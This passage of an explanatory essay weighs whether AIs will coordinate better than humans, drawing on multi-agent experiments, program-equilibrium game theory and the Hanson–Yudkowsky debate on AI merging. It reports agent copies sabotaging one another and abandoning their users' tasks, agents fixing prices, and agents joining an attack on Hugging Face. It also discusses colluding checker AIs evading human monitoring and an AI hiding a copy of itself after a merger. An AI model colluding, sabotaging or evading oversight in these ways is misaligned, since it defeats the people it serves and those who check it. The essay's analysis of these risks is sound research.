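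These results support Hanson's claim that shared values do not guarantee coordinated action. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AIs will coordinate better than humans, because there were no human teams to compare, and human teams also neglect responsibilities. The programmers in the basic design also could not message one another. A job title and a document repaired most of the damage, so this particular coordination problem may be easy to remove once someone has noticed it.

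Copies have a harder problem when they serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In the computing task, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent when they could exchange messages and 7 percent when they could not. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

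Some failures had ordinary causes. In group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, and the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent it. But the message had reached that agent's working context before it acted in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the rule. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 70 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent.

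So running on the same model did not give these agents a common purpose, and reconciling their users' aims involved real losses. The experiment provides little evidence on whether AIs will coordinate better with one another than with humans, because no human took part in the bargaining. Its comparison also favours Yudkowsky in one respect, because if one agent serving everyone does better than many, users have a reason to hand their affairs to a single system.

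Anthropic found sharper conflict and more signs of progress in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Its researchers had three copies of one model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon began sabotaging each other's work. With two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though Mythos-class models often locked the other copies out first. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest for the best-performing version, and the losers gave up the task their users had set.

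That is a small example of AIs putting a settlement among themselves ahead of instructions from humans. Anthropic reported another from a pricing game with three to eight sellers. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. The game shows that separate agents, each told to maximise its own profit, can cooperate against outsiders with very little communication, but it does not show that AIs fix prices better than human firms, which do it too.

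The clearest real case, and a more alarming one, is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and that about 700 of them joined the attack. This is evidence that AIs can coordinate at scale without human permission. It is weaker evidence about bargaining between rivals, because the agents faced similar tasks and could share discoveries without losing them, so they had little to divide.

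Training may have made the agents more willing to cooperate. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI blames part of the behaviour on training models to work under a coordinating agent, which taught them to defer to other agents. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* had predicted that developers would start training agents to cooperate instead of prompting them to. If that training works, the idle teammates and unread messages in earlier systems will be a poor guide to what later ones can do. Rival companies' agents would still have to decide who gets what.

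## Whether AIs could bind themselves by showing their code or merging

Rivals who don't share values need some other reason to believe each other's promises. People rely on courts, deposits and reputations. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson suggested that an AI could also let the other side examine its mind. Drawing on his work on self-deception, he warned that if people could show one another their current beliefs, self-deception might shift to the process that produces those beliefs.

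A financial adviser who earns a commission on one fund, for instance, may sincerely believe it is the best because he has never looked at its bad years. A scan of his beliefs would find no lie. An AI company could deliberately give its negotiating agent a sincere but false belief by training it on documents that make the company look poorer than it is. Hanson proposed an audit trail showing where beliefs came from. This would make inspection more expensive, though perhaps still much cheaper than a lawsuit.

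Source code reveals more than a list of beliefs does, because it determines what a program will do in situations that haven't arisen yet. Yudkowsky relied on this kind of inspection when he argued in the 2008 debate that AIs could police their advisers far more easily than people can.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how reading code could make a promise credible. The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AIs. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Two selfish players will both defect and get 1 point each.

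In Tennenholtz's version, the players submit programs, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could score higher by changing only their own program. One simple program, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it earn 3 points each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even without a court or future dealings.

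CliqueBot is fragile, because one extra space in the other program's text makes it defect. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour instead of comparing text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. If the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

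Two DupocBots can cooperate even though their conditions seem circular, since each will cooperate only after proving that the other will. The explanation uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It says that whenever a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of P existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can establish this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Each program therefore finds the proof and cooperates. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that this still works when the search for a proof has a limit, as long as the limit is high enough.

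These results show that cooperation is possible, but not certain. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and so are some pairs that carry out an unequal deal. Suppose Bob's program always cooperates with Ann's, while Ann's cooperates with Bob's only half the time, and each defects against any other program. Ann averages 4 points and Bob 1.5, but Bob can't do better by changing his program, because he would then get at most 1. He would prefer the reverse arrangement, but if each player submits the program that suits them best, the two won't match and both players get 1. Reading each other's code solves the players' trust problem here, but they still have to agree on who gets what.

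The theory also assumes that each side can understand the other's code and knows that the other will run that code and not a different program. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption. In practice, one AI may be able to question another without seeing its internal workings, or may know only that both come from the same company. The researchers therefore studied programs that are given probabilities for which program they face. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that programs could sustain in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged when higher-scoring programs spread through a population.

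Duclaux and colleagues see this cooperation as a possible danger. Some safety methods use one AI to challenge or check another, and these methods fail if the two AIs protect each other instead of reporting what they find. If collusion depends on how much the AIs know about each other, developers can make it harder by limiting that knowledge.

### Language models as players

Language models can already play this game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84 percent of the time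 when they had replaced nearly every meaningful name in the code with random text. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

The researchers then had agents running on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. The programs could read their opponents' code as they ran, and between matches each agent could study its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not outscore their opponents by much.

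These were 2025 models, and later ones are far more capable, so reading short programs is unlikely to be an obstacle. But the agents were reading Python scripts, not each other's minds. A company could let its agent hand a decision to a short script that a rival's agent could check. Someone would still have to guarantee that only this script controlled the money. The two companies might run it on a neutral computer, much as house buyers leave a deposit with a third party. People could use the same service, with an AI's help if they couldn't read code. This kind of inspection fits easily into the world of shared institutions that Hanson describes.

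AIs would gain a larger advantage over people if they could inspect each other's whole minds. But a neural network's behaviour comes from training, not line-by-line programming, and is spread across billions of numbers. One critic compared AIs reading each other's code to humans trying to coordinate by reading each other's brain scans. Better methods of interpreting networks could weaken this objection, and AIs might help invent them.

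### Merging into a single agent

Wei Dai proposed a more radical way for AIs to bind themselves in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Two AIs could replace their separate goals with one compromise goal, each checking that the other had made the change. Or they could jointly build a successor with the compromise goal and give it everything they own. The blog Bayesian Investor, in *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), describes the ideal version for the AIs, in which they read each other's code, negotiate terms that give each as much control over the future as it could expect to win, and adopt a shared goal that reflects the bargain.

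Avoiding war is one example of what AIs might gain by binding themselves. In the discussion of his post, Dai imagined two countries that both know A would have a 90 percent chance of beating B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. If the winner would take property worth $10 trillion, war is worth $8 trillion to A (a 90 percent chance of the prize, minus the cost) and nothing to B, whose 10 percent chance only covers its cost. Any peaceful split that gives A more than $8 trillion but less than $10 trillion leaves both better off than war would.

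Such a split works only if something enforces it. Dai imagined the two sides rolling a ten-sided die instead of fighting, with A taking everything on nine of the faces. If the tenth face comes up, A still has its army and can attack, which raises B's overall chance of losing everything from 90 to 99 percent. B might instead surrender in return for $1 trillion, but A could take the money back once it ruled B's territory.

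Merging would remove this temptation, because after the handover neither A nor B would have its own army to break the deal with. The successor would serve B's goals to the agreed extent because it wants to, so B would no longer need the power to punish it.

People have tried weaker versions of merging. One comment compared building a successor to raising a child, who learns much of its outlook from its parents. Dai replied that people usually hand their property to their children as late as possible, whereas AIs would hand theirs to a successor as soon as they could. Another comment pointed out that noble families arranged marriages to avoid conflicts, and a child of such a marriage might inherit from both families. But AIs would have much more control over what their successor wanted than any parent has over a child.

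Dai concluded that if AIs can merge, they won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so Hanson's plan of protecting humans through those laws would probably fail. Dai's second conclusion, about safety research, was that if merging gives AIs a large advantage, the AIs that humans can still correct will be at a disadvantage. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that doesn't, because the humans could later undo the bargain.

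### The objections in 2019

Hanson commented that he found the claim that AI is vastly better at coordination "implausible on its face", but was open to argument. Dai asked whether Hanson had considered merging in particular. Dai thought most coordination costs came from differences in values, so he also quoted Hanson's earlier remark that agents with identical values may still coordinate badly, and asked what the other obstacles were.

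Dai then gave an argument that did not depend on merging. Evolution has explored only a small part of the range of possible minds, and AI designers will explore much more of it. Some of those minds must be much better at coordinating than people are, and designers will look for them because coordination is a competitive advantage. Dai conceded that designers might have to give up some coordination ability for other abilities, but he saw no specific reason to expect this.

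Another commenter doubted that competition always rewards cooperation. An organism does even better if it can benefit from others' cooperation without contributing, which is one reason animals still fight. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to ensure it was mutual. His argument then depends on the mechanism again. The wide range of possible minds makes it likely that AIs will eventually coordinate better than humans, but it doesn't show that they will do so vastly better, or how soon, unless inspection or merging can be done with few resources.

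One obstacle to merging is that AIs may not have explicit goals to combine. A neural network's goals may be mixed up with everything else it has learned. Dai replied that two AIs need not write their goals as formulas. They might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and build a successor that serves a weighted average of both. If some AIs could not do this, others nearly as intelligent could, and would win because they could merge.

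Even when two AIs have clear goals, choosing how much weight their merged successor should give each goal is difficult. Suppose A wants staples and B wants paperclips, and a tonne of steel makes a million staples or half a million paperclips. A successor that values each staple and each paperclip equally will make only staples. If B insists that one paperclip count as much as three staples, the successor will make only paperclips. After the merger, a new machine that makes more of either product from a tonne of steel could reverse the outcome. The AIs could avoid this by telling the successor to divide the steel in fixed shares, but they would have to bargain over the shares.

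Disagreement about the future also complicates merging. Critch has proved that the best available deals between two parties who disagree give more weight over time to whichever predicts better. Each may accept this because it expects to be right, but the one that turns out to be wrong could end up with very little influence over the successor.

A commenter objected that bargaining is a large obstacle to human cooperation, from children fighting over a toy to countries at war. Dai thought enforcement was usually a larger obstacle. He argued that big companies suffer from shirking, infighting and red tape because their members can't enforce an agreement to stop. He also argued that universities reward academics for publishing papers partly because a deal to reward work on the most important problems would be much harder to enforce.

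In the war example, bargaining can fail even if a deal would be perfectly enforceable. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 90 percent, but B puts its own at 40 percent instead of 10. A won't accept less than $8 trillion, and B now expects $3 trillion from fighting, so together they want $11 trillion when there is only $10 trillion to divide. With these costs, a peaceful split exists only if the two estimates add up to less than 120 percent. AIs that could inspect each other's forces might agree on the odds. But some weapons, such as a secret way into the enemy's computers, stop working once the enemy has seen them. Sealed inspections that reveal only a yes or no, like those Hanson imagined for ems, might solve this problem too.

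AIs may also find it easier to cheat. A person has one body and finds it hard to hide from a government, but an AI could leave copies of itself on computers around the world. It might merge in public and keep a hidden copy with its old goals. That copy would own little at first, but the merged AI would have to keep looking for it. Dai's proposal works best if each party can verify where all the other's copies and resources are, which takes much more than reading its code.

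### Whether many AIs would act as one

Yudkowsky gave the starkest version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 34, he argued that humans can't take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any person) because humans can't reason reliably about the AIs' code. He thought that in a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences with different goals, the natural outcome was that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

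Item 35 applies this to people who hope to use one AI to check another. Suppose one AI secretly wants staples and designs a tiny machine, and another secretly wants paperclips and has to approve the design. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design, even without knowing what the checker wants. Or the design could contain hidden code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. A sufficiently capable checker would see the offer and could verify it, but the humans relying on the checker would know only that it had approved the design.

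Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develop the point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate or several will coexist. If there are several, they suggest, the AIs might inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. They might also supervise the construction of a third AI to represent them all. Humans could not join such a project, they argue, because humans could not design a trustworthy mind or tell a fair proposal from one that would cheat them.

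In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky claimed, "quite implausibly I think", that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system and so defeat the checks that competition provides. Hanson argued that competition usually limits harm, since armies restrain each other and workers can leave a bad employer. He expected that AIs would likewise have AI competitors, and that humans would have AI advisers.

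Item 34 claims less than Hanson's summary suggests, since 20 AIs could exclude humans and remain separate. Item 35, that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, is closer to his summary. It also challenges Hanson's point about advisers. An AI adviser could help a human judge a complicated proposal, but only if the other side could not win it over. Humans would need at least one capable AI that they had good reason to trust.

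In the comments on *Linkpost: Robin Hanson, Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson said he could believe that AIs would become powerful, but he doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. His critic had compared humans among AIs to horses among humans. Hanson replied that horses did not build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human started out serving a particular horse.

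The critic answered with an invented island, Atlantis, whose people hire Europeans from 1500 onwards but never learn European science. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run the economy. Although the Europeans all arrived as servants or traders on terms the Atlanteans chose, the critic found it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control. The story weakens Hanson's point about how AIs enter society, because AIs that start out working on human terms may not keep doing so. But the Europeans share languages and a homeland that set them apart from their employers, and AIs that worked for rival owners might have less in common. The critic also accepted that developers might prevent a coalition by rewarding AIs for betraying one another, though he didn't expect them to do so by default.

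Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of Mechanize, where Assadi works, takes a position between these two. He expects some AIs eventually to coordinate much better than humans can. But he thinks this ability will grow gradually and will be only modestly above the human level when humans hand over control of the world. Power would then concentrate in steps that people could foresee, and they could pull back if the dangers grew too large. He adds that even powerful agents usually lose less by working within the law than by going to war, so a group that coordinates unusually well would not necessarily bring down the legal system.

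Someone pointed out to Barnett that gradual improvement could still lead to AIs that act as one agent. His optimism depends on how people respond to the warning that gradual improvement gives them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were an early warning, and Duclaux and colleagues note that some of them ended their own runs to obtain information for others. But if Dai is right that coordination gives AIs a competitive edge, any company that kept its agents from coordinating would risk losing business to one that didn't.

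### Coordination inside one large AI

Merging would also move many coordination problems inside the new agent without solving them. Hanson raised this difficulty in *AI Risk, Again* (2023) while discussing a single AI that suddenly outgrows the rest of the world. Such a system would have to be extremely good at managing "its now-enormous internal coordination problems". He also pointed out that leaders of today's organisations use their positions to enrich themselves at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. He treats these gains as a rough measure of how hard it is to control any large organisation.

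A critic replied that training already solves a problem of this kind. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts all the numbers in a neural network to improve its score on one objective. The critic suspected that Microsoft would be far more powerful if its chief executive, Satya Nadella, could directly adjust every employee's brain to raise the share price. Unlike employees, the parts of a network have no careers to protect, and training can alter any part that lowers the score.

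This is a good answer for a single network, but an AI that ran much of the world economy would more likely consist of a vast number of copies, each with different information and a different job. The programmers in the sepsis experiment ran on identical networks and still failed to check whether their combined program worked. Developers could train the copies as a team, but they would need a score that measured what the whole team was supposed to achieve, and each copy would still have to decide which of its discoveries the others needed to know.
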